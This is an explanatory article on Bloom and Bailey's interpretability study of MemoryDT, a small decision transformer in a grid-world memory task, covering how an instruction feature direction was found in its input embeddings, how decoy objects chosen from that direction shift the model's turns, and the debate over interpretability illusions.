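# Feature directions and adversarial observations in MemoryDT, a small decision transformer

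## The memory task and the model trained on it

MemoryDT is a small neural network that imitates agents in a grid world, where the agent has to remember which of two objects it saw at the start. Bloom and Bailey (2023) reported in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* that a single direction in the space of the network's input vectors encodes which object the agent saw. They used that direction to predict which extra objects, placed in the opening view, would make the model act as if the agent had seen the other of the two, and this prediction was mostly correct.

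The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. MemoryDT is a transformer, the same kind of network as today's language models, with a little over a million parameters. Joseph Bloom trained it in 2023, and Jay Bailey joined him for the analysis. A person can write the correct rule for the task in one line, so researchers have a fair idea of what the model should represent.

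### The task

MiniGrid is a library of small two-dimensional worlds for testing learning agents. In its memory task, according to the Farama Foundation's *Memory* page, the agent starts in a small room with one object in it, goes down a narrow hallway, and reaches a split with an object at each end. The agent has to go to the object that matches the one in the starting room. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or runs out of time. Researchers still use the task as a memory benchmark, for example in *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2026).

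In the version that MemoryDT learned, the objects are always a key and a ball. Bloom and Bailey call the object beside the agent at the start the *instruction*, and the two at the end of the corridor the *targets*. Episodes differ only in which object is the instruction and which target is on which side, so there are four possible layouts.

The agent sees a 7 by 7 window of squares that moves and turns with it. Positions are written (column, row), counting from zero at the top left, and the agent is at (3,6), the middle of the bottom row. At the start, the instruction is at (2,6), immediately to the agent's left, and the targets are at (1,2) and (5,2), four rows ahead. After one step forward, the instruction is below the window and out of view. The best possible episode takes six actions: four steps forward, a turn to the left or right, and one more step onto the square next to the target.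 At the turn, the agent can see both targets but has not seen the instruction for four steps.

Let *A* be 1 if the instruction is a key and 0 if it is a ball. Let *B* be 1 if the key is the right-hand target and 0 if it is the left-hand one. The correct turn is left exactly when the exclusive-or (XOR) of *A* and *B* is 1, meaning that one of them is 1 but not both.

| Instruction (*A*) | Targets, left and right (*B*) | *A* XOR *B* | Correct turn |
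|---|---|---|---|
| key (1) | key, ball (0) | 1 | left |
| key (1) | ball, key (1) | 0 | right |
| ball (0) | key, ball (0) | 0 | right |
| ball (0) | ball, key (1) | 1 | left |

An agent that knows only that the instruction is a key could be in either of the top two rows, which call for opposite turns. Knowing only the target layout isn't enough either, because the correct turn for each layout depends on the instruction. Changing either fact alone changes the correct turn, which is useful for experiments. If the model has learned the rule, any change in what it detects about the instruction should change its choice.

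No weighted sum can compute XOR. Suppose a score *uA* + *vB* + *w* were positive for "left" and negative for "right". The scores of the two "left" rows add up to *u* + *v* + 2*w*, and so do the scores of the two "right" rows, but the same number cannot be both positive and negative. The opening view already contains both the instruction and the targets, but MemoryDT turns a view into a vector purely by addition, so, as Bloom and Bailey point out, it cannot solve the whole task at the input. Its later layers have to combine the two facts.

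### Decision transformers and reward-to-go

In ordinary, *online* reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try actions to see what happens.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed treating the offline problem the way language modelling treats text. Each episode becomes a sequence of tokens, the units that a transformer processes, with three tokens for every timestep: the reward-to-go, the state (what the agent observes) and the action. The reward-to-go (RTG) at time *t* is the sum of all rewards from *t* to the end of the episode, which researchers can calculate because the episode has already been recorded. The transformer is trained only to predict each recorded action from everything before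 it, and receives no reward for reaching a goal.

After training, the experimenter can steer the model by choosing the RTG. A high value prompts the model for the kind of action that came before a high reward in the recordings. After each step, the experimenter subtracts any reward received from the RTG and continues. Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model trained only on random walks through a graph. When given the highest possible return as its target, the model produces shortest paths, even though its training data contained no expert demonstrations. On Atari games, simulated robots and a key-and-door task, their decision transformer matched or beat the leading offline methods of the time that didn't use a model of the environment.

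In the memory task the only reward comes at the end, so the RTG stays the same throughout an episode. Success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) and failure earns 0. Bloom and Bailey give 0.892 as the highest reward an agent can get, which the formula yields for six steps out of a limit of 50. An RTG of 0.892 therefore conditions the model on success and an RTG of 0 on failure.

Bloom (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, found that with a high RTG the model walks to the end of the corridor and turns to the matching object, except in one layout, where it turns back to look at the instruction again. With an RTG of 0, it goes to the wrong object. A lower positive reward should correspond to a slower success, but the model did not learn that relation. Bloom calls MemoryDT an "agent simulator" rather than an agent because the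 RTG determines whether it imitates a player who succeeds or one who fails.

### Training data and architecture

To get recordings, Bloom first trained an online agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the episode from step to step. Once it solved the task reliably, he recorded 24,000 episodes of it playing, a third at temperature 1 and the rest at temperature 5.

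Temperature sets how random the agent's choices are. The agent gives every action a score, called a logit, and picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(logit / temperature). If the logit for "forward" is 5 higher than the logit for "left", the odds in favour of "forward" are about 148 to 1 at temperature 1 and about 2.7 to 1 at temperature 5. So most of the training data comes from a competent agent acting very erratically. Bloom wanted this because it pushed the agent off its usual route while leaving some episodes in which it recovered. A set of flawless episodes would also have contained no examples that matched an RTG of 0.

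The recordings also contain a fair number of pointless moves. Only the first three of MiniGrid's seven actions (left, right, forward, pick up, drop, toggle and done) help in this task. But PPO training included a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, and according to Bloom, the agent learned to earn it with actions that did nothing. MemoryDT learned some of this behaviour. With an RTG of 0, it spreads its probability more widely and gives some to the useless actions.

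MemoryDT itself has three layers. Every token passes through them as a vector of 256 numbers. Each layer contains eight attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, with 32 dimensions per head. The context, meaning the stretch of the episode that the model can take in at once, is 26 tokens or nine timesteps. (Nine timesteps of three tokens would be 27, but the last action is the one to predict.)

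By the decisive turn, the model has received only five observations, the opening view and one after each step forward. Blank padding fills the earlier slots, so the opening view is in the fifth slot and the current view is in the ninth. Unlike the recurrent agent, the model keeps no running summary, so it must use attention to get any information about the instruction from the fifth slot. Bloom checked this by switching the instruction from a key to a ball and transplanting internal values between the two runs. The information moved directly from the fifth observation to the ninth, from which the model predicts the turn.

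### How a view becomes a vector

Bloom had learned from an earlier model that the encoding of the grid matters a lot. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) describes that model, which received MiniGrid's own code numbers, such as 6 for a ball and 8 for a goal square. The balls were obstacles in that game, so the number for an obstacle was three quarters of the number for a goal. Some of the resulting agents dodged the obstacles but also tried to avoid the goal.

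MemoryDT receives each observation as a 7 by 7 by 20 array of yes-or-no facts, with 20 facts for each of the 49 squares in the window. In MiniGrid's scheme, 11 of the 20 concern the kind of object, six its colour and three its state (whether a door is open, closed or locked). The encoder in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* sets exactly three facts per square to true, one of each type, so 147 of the 980 possible facts hold in any one view.

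Bloom and Bailey call each fact a *vocabulary item*. "Key at (2,6)" is one, and "green at (2,6)" is another. Each item has its own vector of 256 numbers, which the model learns during training, and the vector for a whole view is the sum of the vectors of all items present in it:

$$O_t = \sum_{i,j,c} I_t(i,j,c)\, f_{i,j,c}$$

Here *i* is the column, *j* is the row and *c* is the channel (one of the 20 kinds of fact). The indicator *I* equals 1 if the fact holds at time *t* and 0 otherwise, and *f* is the learned vector for that fact. The result, *O*, is the *observation embedding*, which is the only information about the view that the rest of the network receives.

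A toy case with invented vectors of two numbers each shows how the sum behaves. Let "key at (2,6)" have the vector (3, 1) and "ball at (2,6)" the vector (−3, 1). For the targets, let "key at (1,2)" be (0, 2) and "ball at (5,2)" be (1, 2). Leave out walls, colours and everything else. If the instruction is a key, the view becomes

(3, 1) + (0, 2) + (1, 2) = (4, 5).

If the instruction is a ball and the targets stay where they are, it becomes

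(−3, 1) + (0, 2) + (1, 2) = (−2, 5).

The difference is (−6, 0), the ball's vector minus the key's. It would be the same whatever else was in the view, because everything else adds the same amount to both sums.

The encoding also contains no geometric information. Before training, "key at (2,6)", "key at (2,5)" and "ball at (2,6)" are three unrelated entries in a list. The model has to learn from the recordings that the first two involve the same kind of object and that the first and third involve the same square.

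The vocabulary has an item for "key at (2,6)" but none for "the instruction is a key". The two coincide in the opening view, but if the agent turns early or looks back, the same instruction appears on a different square of its window, and a different vocabulary item represents it. A key at (1,2) is normally a target and gives no information about the instruction. The model has a separate vector for each item by design, but it must learn in training any common representation of "the instruction is a key" across the squares where the instruction can appear. Bloom and Bailey's result concerns this learned representation, which they call the instruction feature.

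### Feature directions, linear representation and superposition

Bloom and Bailey use *feature* to mean any property of the input, such as "there is a key at (0,5)" or "the correct action is right". A *feature direction* is a direction in the space of vectors such that a vector's position along it encodes the property. The dot product of the vector with the direction, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, gives that position. In the toy case, the direction (1, 0) encodes the instruction, and the dot product is 4 when the instruction is a key and −2 when it is a ball. One can also change what a vector encodes by moving it along the direction.

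The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that neural networks represent features as directions of this sort. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, not as a law.

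The weak version has the opposite problem, since hardly any finding could refute it. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation can be tested only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Bloom and Bailey's claim specifies all four: MemoryDT, its observation embeddings, key versus ball as the instruction, and views from the memory task. Part of the linearity is there by design, including a direction for "key at (2,6)", because the embedding is a sum and each vocabulary item has its own vector. It remains open whether one direction represents the instruction wherever it appears, and whether the later layers use that direction.

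A network uses *superposition* when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 256 dimensions has room for at most 256 directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes what Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call *interference*, where a reading along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that, in very small networks, superposition is beneficial when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, though the network then needs nonlinear steps to filter out the interference.

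MemoryDT has 980 vocabulary items and 256 dimensions, so the items' vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. Many items never occur in this task (there is no lava in the corridor, for instance), so the shortage of dimensions is less severe than these numbers suggest. Vectors may also overlap because two items carry the same information about the instruction, in which case a model can gain by giving their vectors a shared component.

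## How the feature directions were found

Bloom and Bailey first examined MemoryDT's trained vectors without running the model, because any component shared by related vocabulary items should be visible in them. They compared the vectors' lengths and directions, picked out groups of items that seemed to belong together, and looked for a direction common to each group.

### Lengths and angles

Each item's vector started out random, with a length of about 0.32. Training changed a vector only if its item appeared in the recordings. The vectors had no weight decay (a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's numbers), so an item that never appeared kept its starting vector. A vector's length is therefore a rough guide to how much the model used its item. The longest vectors were mostly for keys and balls, along with "green" and some other potentially useful facts. They included "ball at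 (2,6)", which is the instruction as seen from the start, and "ball at (0,6)". The second is harder to explain because, according to Bloom and Bailey, a ball should appear there only if the agent has moved it.

To compare directions, they used cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.06 of zero, so a value of 0.5 or −0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

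Bloom and Bailey plotted a heatmap of the similarity between the vectors for every pair of the 98 key and ball items. Many items had vectors unlike any other, and most of these vectors were short and had barely changed in training. Among the rest, the vectors for a key and a ball on the same square tended to point in nearly opposite directions, while the vectors for items that occur together tended to point the same way. For example, "key at (1,2)" and "ball at (5,2)" make up one of the two target layouts as seen from the start, and their vectors were very similar.

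Occurring together can't fully explain the similarity. Keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2) also had similar vectors, and an ordinary view never contains two of them, because there is only one instruction and the agent sees it on one square at a time. Bloom and Bailey suggest that the vectors are alike because the items imply the same thing about what the agent should do.

### From clusters to groups

To find such groups, they reordered the heatmap with a clustering algorithm. The algorithm starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two nearest clusters, measuring distance between their closest members. They then interpreted the clusters by working out where the agent could be standing when each item was true.

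| What the agent sees | Where it stands | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | at the start | (2,6) |
| Instruction | on the way, after turning left early | (1,5), (0,5) |
| Instruction | further on, looking back | (4,2), (4,3) |
| Targets | at the start | (1,2), (5,2) |
| Targets | at the end of the corridor | (1,6), (5,6) |

The agent's movements explain the less obvious squares. If the agent walks four steps and turns around, the instruction object that was beside it on the left is now four rows ahead and one column to the right, at (4,2). If it walks three steps before turning around, the object is at (4,3). If it walks three steps and turns left, the object is one row ahead and three columns to the left, at (0,5).

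### The instruction feature

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It subtracts the average vector from each vector, then computes the dot product of each result with a candidate direction. The first component is the direction that gives the largest sum of squared dot products. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that gives the largest sum, and so on. The proportion of the variance that a component explains is its sum divided by the total for all components.

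Here is a case with invented vectors:

- key at (2,6): (3, 1)
- ball at (2,6): (−3, −1)
- key at (4,2): (3, −1)
- ball at (4,2): (−3, 1)

The average is zero. The squared first entries add up to 36 and the squared second entries to 4, so the first component is (1, 0) and explains 90% of the variance. Both keys score 3 on it and both balls score −3, whichever square they are on.

PCA on the whole vocabulary had not been informative, so Bloom and Bailey ran it on only the instruction group, the eight vectors for keys and balls at (2,6), (4,2), (4,3) and (0,5). The first component separated keys from balls regardless of square and explained about 60% of the variance. The first two components together explained 85.12%. Eight equally long vectors at right angles to one another would give seven components, each explaining about 14% of the variance.

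These percentages deserve somewhat less weight because the vectors were grouped partly for their similarity. The separation alone also proves little, because in 256 dimensions some direction almost always separates eight vectors into any two sets. But PCA received no labels, and the direction of greatest variance was the one that distinguishes a key from a ball.

Bloom and Bailey got better evidence from what they call a *feature map*. They computed the dot product of the first component with each of the 98 key and ball vectors, 90 of which had not been used in the PCA, and arranged the scores in two 7 by 7 grids that match the agent's view. The direction was present to varying degrees at many squares where the agent might see the instruction, and a key and a ball on the same square tended to have scores of similar size and opposite sign. Since the encoding does not connect one square with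 another, the model must have learned to use a common direction for them.

The observation embedding is a sum, so each score in the feature map is the amount by which a particular object on a particular square would move the embedding along the instruction direction. A key with a high positive score should therefore make the view look more like one in which the instruction is a key, even if the key isn't the instruction.

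The second component explains about a quarter of the variance and is harder to interpret. It seemed to distinguish an instruction seen from the start from one seen when looking back, but with the sign reversed between keys and balls. This reversal is expected if keys and balls form opposite pairs, because a ball's vector is then the negative of its paired key's, and their scores have opposite signs on every direction. No component of such a group can therefore represent the agent's standpoint alone. In the invented case, scores on the second component, (0, 1), are positive for the key at (2,6) and the ball at (4,2) and negative for the other two.

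Two other observations count against the standpoint reading. Keys and balls at (4,3) barely registered on the second component, though the agent sees them from nearly the same standpoint as those at (4,2). Objects at (3,4) did register, though that is where a *target* appears on the usual route after the agent turns to face it. Bloom and Bailey suspect that there may be a second meaningful feature that PCA failed to isolate.

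### The target features

The target group consists of the keys and balls at (1,2), (5,2), (1,6) and (5,6). Its first two components explain 83.69% of the variance, and here both have a fairly clear meaning. The first represents the target layout as seen from the start, at (1,2) and (5,2). It also has slight traces at (1,3) and (1,4), which the left-hand target passes through as the agent approaches. The second represents the layout as seen from the end of the corridor, at (1,6) and (5,6).

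Within each standpoint, the four vectors lie close to one line. From the starting position, "key at (1,2)" and "ball at (5,2)" point one way, and "ball at (1,2)" and "key at (5,2)" point the other. One line is enough because the four items together encode a single yes-or-no fact, whether the key is on the left.

Unlike the instruction, the targets have no strong common direction across standpoints. Bloom and Bailey saw only a faint hint of one in the heatmap, and they suspect that longer training would have strengthened it. A common direction may have been of little use, because the targets are still in view at the decisive turn, while the instruction is not. Also, an agent that turns round at the end of the corridor sees the targets on the same two squares with left and right swapped, so "key at (1,6)" does not always mean the same layout.

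### Superposition, or one variable with two values?

Bloom and Bailey interpret this geometry as two kinds of superposition: *isotropic*, where features spread out roughly evenly because any overlap causes interference, and *anisotropic*, where related features cluster together. The contrast comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues broke down the activity of a one-layer language model into thousands of features and found that similar ones clustered. Several features responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One of these responded to single digits and another to letters, yet both predicted largely the same next tokens. Bricken and colleagues suspect that features cluster mainly because they have similar effects on the output, and less because they are active together.

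Key vectors at different instruction squares fit that description well, so Bloom and Bailey call the instruction group anisotropic. The target group, with its two nearly unrelated axes, is closer to isotropic. Both groups also contain *antipodal pairs*, vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, which small networks are known to use to fit features into fewer dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress 12 correlated features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. With 6 to 10 dimensions, the network that could set negative outputs to zero arranged the features in antipodal pairs. When one feature of a pair was active, its partner's output was negative, so the network set it to zero. With 12 dimensions, there was room for every feature and the overlap disappeared.

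Lack of space probably doesn't explain the antipodal pairs in MemoryDT. The opening view always has either a key or a ball at (2,6), never both. Let *k* and *b* be their vectors, let *m* be the average of the two, and write *k* = *m* + *d* and *b* = *m* − *d*. The sum includes *m* whichever object is there, so only the *d* term carries information about the instruction. If training makes *d* large and leaves *m* small, the two vectors approach *d* and −*d*, and so become antipodal even in a space with thousands of unused dimensions.

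This argument may also explain why the pairs are only *nearly* opposite. Bloom and Bailey leave that question open, though they mention that the model may simply be undertrained. The average of two random vectors of length 0.32 has a length of about 0.23. If *m* kept that length while *d* grew to length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity of *k* and *b* would be about −0.9.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for superposition: the model represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions overlap, and each feature can be recovered from the combined vector. MemoryDT's feature directions do overlap. But a shortage of dimensions has not been established, because all 98 key and ball items would fit at right angles in 256 dimensions and nobody has counted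 how many of the other items the model represents. Bloom and Bailey also did not test whether the model can still tell a key at (2,6) from a key at (4,2).

Whether an antipodal pair counts as one feature or two is partly a matter of convention. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that many concepts run along a two-way axis, such as positive and negative sentiment. Common tools for extracting features allow only values of zero or above, so they have to represent such an axis as two opposite directions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues that this restriction can split one coherent direction into two mutually exclusive units. By this reasoning, a key and a ball at (2,6) are the positive and negative values of one variable.

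The clustering across squares has a similar explanation. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that mark the presence of something from features that encode a value, and they show that values can produce orderly geometry without any superposition. They trained a network to give the relative direction of pairs of US cities, and the learned city vectors contained a map. A linear readout fitted on some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an *R*² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Nearby cities had similar vectors because the task depends on location, not because the network had too few dimensions. MemoryDT's task depends on whether the instruction is a key or a ball, so it makes sense that items indicating the same instruction have similar vectors.

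Prieto and colleagues also found that clusters in their compression networks were most prominent when space was very limited or when training included weight decay. MemoryDT's item vectors had no weight decay, and it is unclear how limited their space was. So although the direction exists whatever we call it, the instruction feature is better described as one signed variable to which many vocabulary items contribute. Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the vocabulary, or within the instruction group if the model also tracks the square.

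### Limits of the method

PCA finds only directions at right angles to one another, but a network's features can lie at other angles. If two equally strong and independent features are 60 degrees apart, the first component falls midway between them and matches neither. Bloom and Bailey advise caution for this reason, and the caution applies most to the second instruction component. The first instruction component is simple to interpret, but it could still be somewhat tilted from the direction that the later layers use.

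The choice of groups also relied on knowledge of the task. Bloom and Bailey used clustering to get candidates without imposing their expectations, but they already had strong expectations about which items were related and interpreted the clusters by looking at views the agent could have. They then ran PCA on only the chosen items, so that the largest variation would be more likely to correspond to the feature they were looking for. The choice wasn't automatic, since they list (1,5) as an instruction square but the PCA group of four squares doesn't include it. This procedure is reasonable for testing a guess, but it wouldn't discover a feature that nobody had thought of.

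They doubt that the clustering step would work on a language model. A word's vector contains many features, and the largest would determine its nearest neighbours and hide the others. They suggest first finding features with trained probes or sparse autoencoders (networks that break a vector down into many candidate features), then measuring which tokens contain them. Even then, clustering may yield little. In the discussion of *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a researcher reported examining about 2,000 clusters of such features from the language model Mistral-7B and finding only two that seemed clearly interesting, the days of the week and the months of the year.

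Every step so far examines stored vectors, not the model's behaviour. A direction can separate keys from balls perfectly in the embeddings and still have no effect on which way the model turns.

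## Adversarial observations and the test of the explanation

Bloom and Bailey tested whether the instruction direction affects behaviour by using it to predict how to fool the model. If keys and balls on many squares all contribute to one sum, two well-placed balls should outweigh the key beside the agent. They added objects of the opposite kind as decoys at (0,5) and (4,2), both squares in the instruction group.

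### Whether a decoy is an adversarial input

Bloom and Bailey define an adversarial input as one that a person or a search process has optimised to fool a model, possibly by exploiting knowledge of its internals. The decoys fit this definition because their squares were chosen using the feature map. Each decoy is a whole extra object, unlike the best-known adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice. The training data never contained an opening view with two such objects.

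The explanation predicts that the decoys will make MemoryDT act as if the instruction were the other object. The true instruction stays at (2,6), so the correct turn does not change, and a model that used only that square would ignore the decoys. Failure alone would be weak evidence for the explanation, because small models often fail on inputs unlike their training data.

The edit also differs from placing a real ball in the grid. Bloom and Bailey added only the vector for the object, without a colour, and only to the opening view. A real ball at (4,2) would have a colour, and after four steps forward it would still be in view, immediately to the agent's right. It would also occupy the square where an agent turning right has to finish, next to the right-hand target. So the experiment tests how the model processes its opening view, not whether someone could mislead the agent by putting objects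 in the grid.

### The prediction as arithmetic

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a key at (2,6), (0,5) or (4,2) adds 1 to the embedding's position along the instruction direction, and that a ball subtracts 1. The rest of the view contributes the same amount every time, so leave it out. When the instruction is a key, the five versions of the opening view that Bloom and Bailey compared have these totals:

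| Opening view | Sum | Total | Share of the swap's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| instruction swapped for a ball | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| ball added at (0,5) | 1 − 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ball added at (4,2) | 1 − 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| balls added at both | 1 − 1 − 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the later layers respond only to the total, two decoys should have the same effect as a real swap. One decoy should weaken the model's preference without reversing it. If the output also changes in proportion to the total, one decoy should have half the effect of a swap.

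### The experiment and its score

Bloom and Bailey ran the most common route, in which the agent has walked forward four times and must now turn. They combined two instructions, two target layouts and two RTG values (0.892 and 0) into eight scenarios, each with all five versions of the opening view. (Their list of edits prints the second decoy square as (2,4), but the results use (4,2).)

In each run they measured the logit difference (LD), the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right". They then scored each decoy edit by its *restored logit difference*:

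$$\text{restored LD}=\frac{LD_{\text{decoy}}-LD_{\text{unchanged}}}{LD_{\text{swapped}}-LD_{\text{unchanged}}}$$

A score of 0 means the decoys had no effect, and 1 means they had the same effect as swapping the instruction. For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 in the unchanged view, −4 after a swap and −2.8 with two decoys. The score is (−2.8 − 4) / (−4 − 4) = 0.85, and right now has the higher logit.

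The score measures the size of a shift, so a high value does not guarantee a different turn. If the logit difference is 6 for the unchanged view and −2 after the swap, a score of 0.7 means a logit difference of 0.4, and left still has a higher logit than right. Bloom and Bailey acknowledge that the ratio hides some variability, but they use it because it makes the trends easy to see.

### What the decoys did

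Bloom and Bailey had expected two decoys together to work as well as a real swap. In MemoryDT the pairs came close but never matched one, mostly scoring between 0.80 and 0.90, with a best score of 0.92.

The effects of single decoys were much less consistent. In about half the cases, one decoy had roughly half the effect, as the proportional account predicts. In some others it had almost none, as if both were needed. The effect also depended on which square held the decoy. With a ball as the instruction, the ball target on the left, the key target on the right and an RTG of 0, a key at (0,5) alone had 0.43 of the effect and a key at (4,2) alone had 0.03. The sum, 0.46, is about half the usual effect of two decoys together.

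To see why, Bloom and Bailey plotted each run's logit difference against the opening view's projection, its dot product with the instruction direction. Two decoys moved the projection less than a real swap did, which may account for the missing 10 to 20%. In the invented numbers, if each decoy subtracted 0.9 instead of 1, the total would be −0.8 and the shift would be 90% of the swap's.

The plots may also explain why single decoys had such uneven effects. In some scenarios the logit difference seemed to follow an S-shaped curve, steep only in the middle, while in others it looked closer to a straight line. Where the curve is steep, two decoys with slightly different projections produce very different outputs. Bloom and Bailey note that the different shapes could also reflect different mechanisms. The decoy experiment had only five views per scenario, so on its own it is weak evidence of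 a curve's shape.

### Moving the embedding directly

The decoys change more than the instruction feature, because each added vector also has components in other directions. Bloom and Bailey therefore changed the feature directly, without adding any object. If *v* is the instruction direction, scaled to length 1, an edit of this kind replaces the embedding *O* with

$$O' = O + a\,v$$

The projection on *v* rises by exactly *a*, and everything at right angles to *v* stays the same. They made this change in all eight scenarios and again plotted the logit difference against the projection. The curves resembled those from the decoy experiment and were clearer. They concluded from this similarity that the instruction feature "entirely explains" the adversarial results.

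### The layout in which the turn does not reverse

Reversing the feature's sign often reversed the model's preferred turn, but not when the key was on the left, the ball was on the right and the RTG was 0.892. Bloom and Bailey conclude that MemoryDT does not quite implement the XOR rule, and they leave the exception for later work.

Bloom's earlier post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, describes a "look-back" behavior in what seems to be the same layout. When the instruction is a key, the key target is on the agent's left and the RTG is about 0.9, the model's action probabilities don't clearly favor turning in either direction. If the agent always takes the most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view. It then turns right again to face the key and goes on to collect the reward.

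This habit would explain the exception, though that is an inference Bloom and Bailey do not make. In this layout, right is the correct turn when the instruction is a ball, and it is also the most probable first move when the instruction is a key, because the look-back begins with a right turn. Reversing the instruction feature would therefore neither produce nor remove a left turn.

Numbers in the earlier post fit this reading. In the look-back layout, the logit difference was −0.066 when the instruction was a key and −8.275 after Bloom switched it to a ball. The switch had a large effect, but both values are negative, so the model favored turning right in both cases. (The post labels these runs RTG 0, which is probably a mistake. It also reports that at RTG 0 the model turns right 88% of the time in this layout with a key as the instruction, whereas a logit difference of −0.066 is nearly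 a tie.) The exception is therefore poor evidence that the model fails to detect the instruction. It fits better with a model that detects it but acts on it in an unusual way.

### The same decoys in a second model

Bloom and Bailey also tried the decoys on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant trained on the same recordings but with different MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Two decoys together came closer to the effect of a real swap than they did in MemoryDT, and in some cases exceeded that effect. Single decoys also had uneven effects in this model. In the scenario with the scores of 0.43 and 0.03, a key at (0,5) again had a larger effect than a key at (4,2).

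The transfer makes it unlikely that the decoys work only because of an accident of one training run. Bloom and Bailey did not find it surprising, because the two models are so similar. The transfer is evidence that the same squares affect both models, but the second model could combine them without using the same direction. Bloom and Bailey report no feature map for that model and no direct intervention on it.

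### Whether the direction explains the whole effect

The direct intervention shows that changing the embedding along the instruction direction is *sufficient* to change the model's preference in most scenarios. "Entirely explains" is a stronger claim because it also requires the direction to be *necessary* for the decoys' effect, meaning that the decoys would have no effect if they left the projection unchanged.

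That could be tested directly. Let *b* be the sum of the decoys' vectors. Adding *b* and then removing its component along *v* gives

$$O' = O + b - (b\cdot v)\,v$$

This view contains everything the decoys add except their effect on the instruction feature. If the model returned to its original preference, that would show that the decoys need the direction to work. Any remaining shift would come from something else. Bloom and Bailey report no such run. The outcome is uncertain because the direction explains only about 60% of the variance among the instruction group's vectors, so the decoys may also add much that lies outside it.

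The two sets of curves provide some indirect evidence. If the rest of the decoys' vectors mattered much, views with decoys should give a different logit difference from directly edited views with the same projection. Bloom and Bailey judged the curves strikingly similar, but they compared them by eye and report no measure of the gap. The rest of a decoy's vector may also interact with the projection, mattering only once the projection has changed. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) warn that activation patching, the standard method of copying internal values from one run into another, can fail to reveal such interactions.

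Bloom and Bailey also don't report a control with random directions. A random direction would be almost at right angles to *v*, so a push of the same length along it should barely affect the turn. If many random pushes changed the turn too, the result for *v* would be less impressive. The regular curves make this unlikely, but the control would take little compute.

The design does help rule out another explanation, that the model misidentified the targets. Under the XOR rule, that mistake would also cause a wrong turn, and (4,2) is right beside a target square. But if the model treated a ball at (4,2) as the right-hand target, the mistake would matter only when that target was really a key. The decoys mostly worked in both layouts, so mistaken targets can't explain the general result.

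### The interpretability illusion

A month after Bloom and Bailey's post, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) objected in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that intervening on a single direction can make a model behave as if a feature had changed, even when the model does not normally use that direction to represent the feature.

Their toy network takes a number *x*, stores it as the three values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. The first value is *disconnected* because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant* because it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third carries *x* to the output.

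If we run the network on 1 and copy in the position along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on 5, the stored values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third value would give the same output, but this edit leaves the third value unchanged. It works because the difference in the disconnected first value activates the dormant second value.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Each sentence in the task named two people, such as Mary and John, and then described John giving something to someone. The model had to supply the name that had appeared only once, here Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying a position along it changes the output in the desired way. In an MLP layer that earlier work had found to play little part in the task, copying along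 the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. With the direction's disconnected component removed, the reduction was 13.5%. Copying the whole layer's activity raised the preference by 8%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the concept of an illusion and the evidence for it. They show that the test for an illusion also rejects the third value in the toy network, which does carry the signal. That direction overlaps with combinations of values that cancel in the output, and removing the overlapping part leaves only 20% of its effect. They argue that such cases reflect how networks spread information across many values. They also point out that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything.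 Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift from one component still matters, because several such components together could change the prediction.

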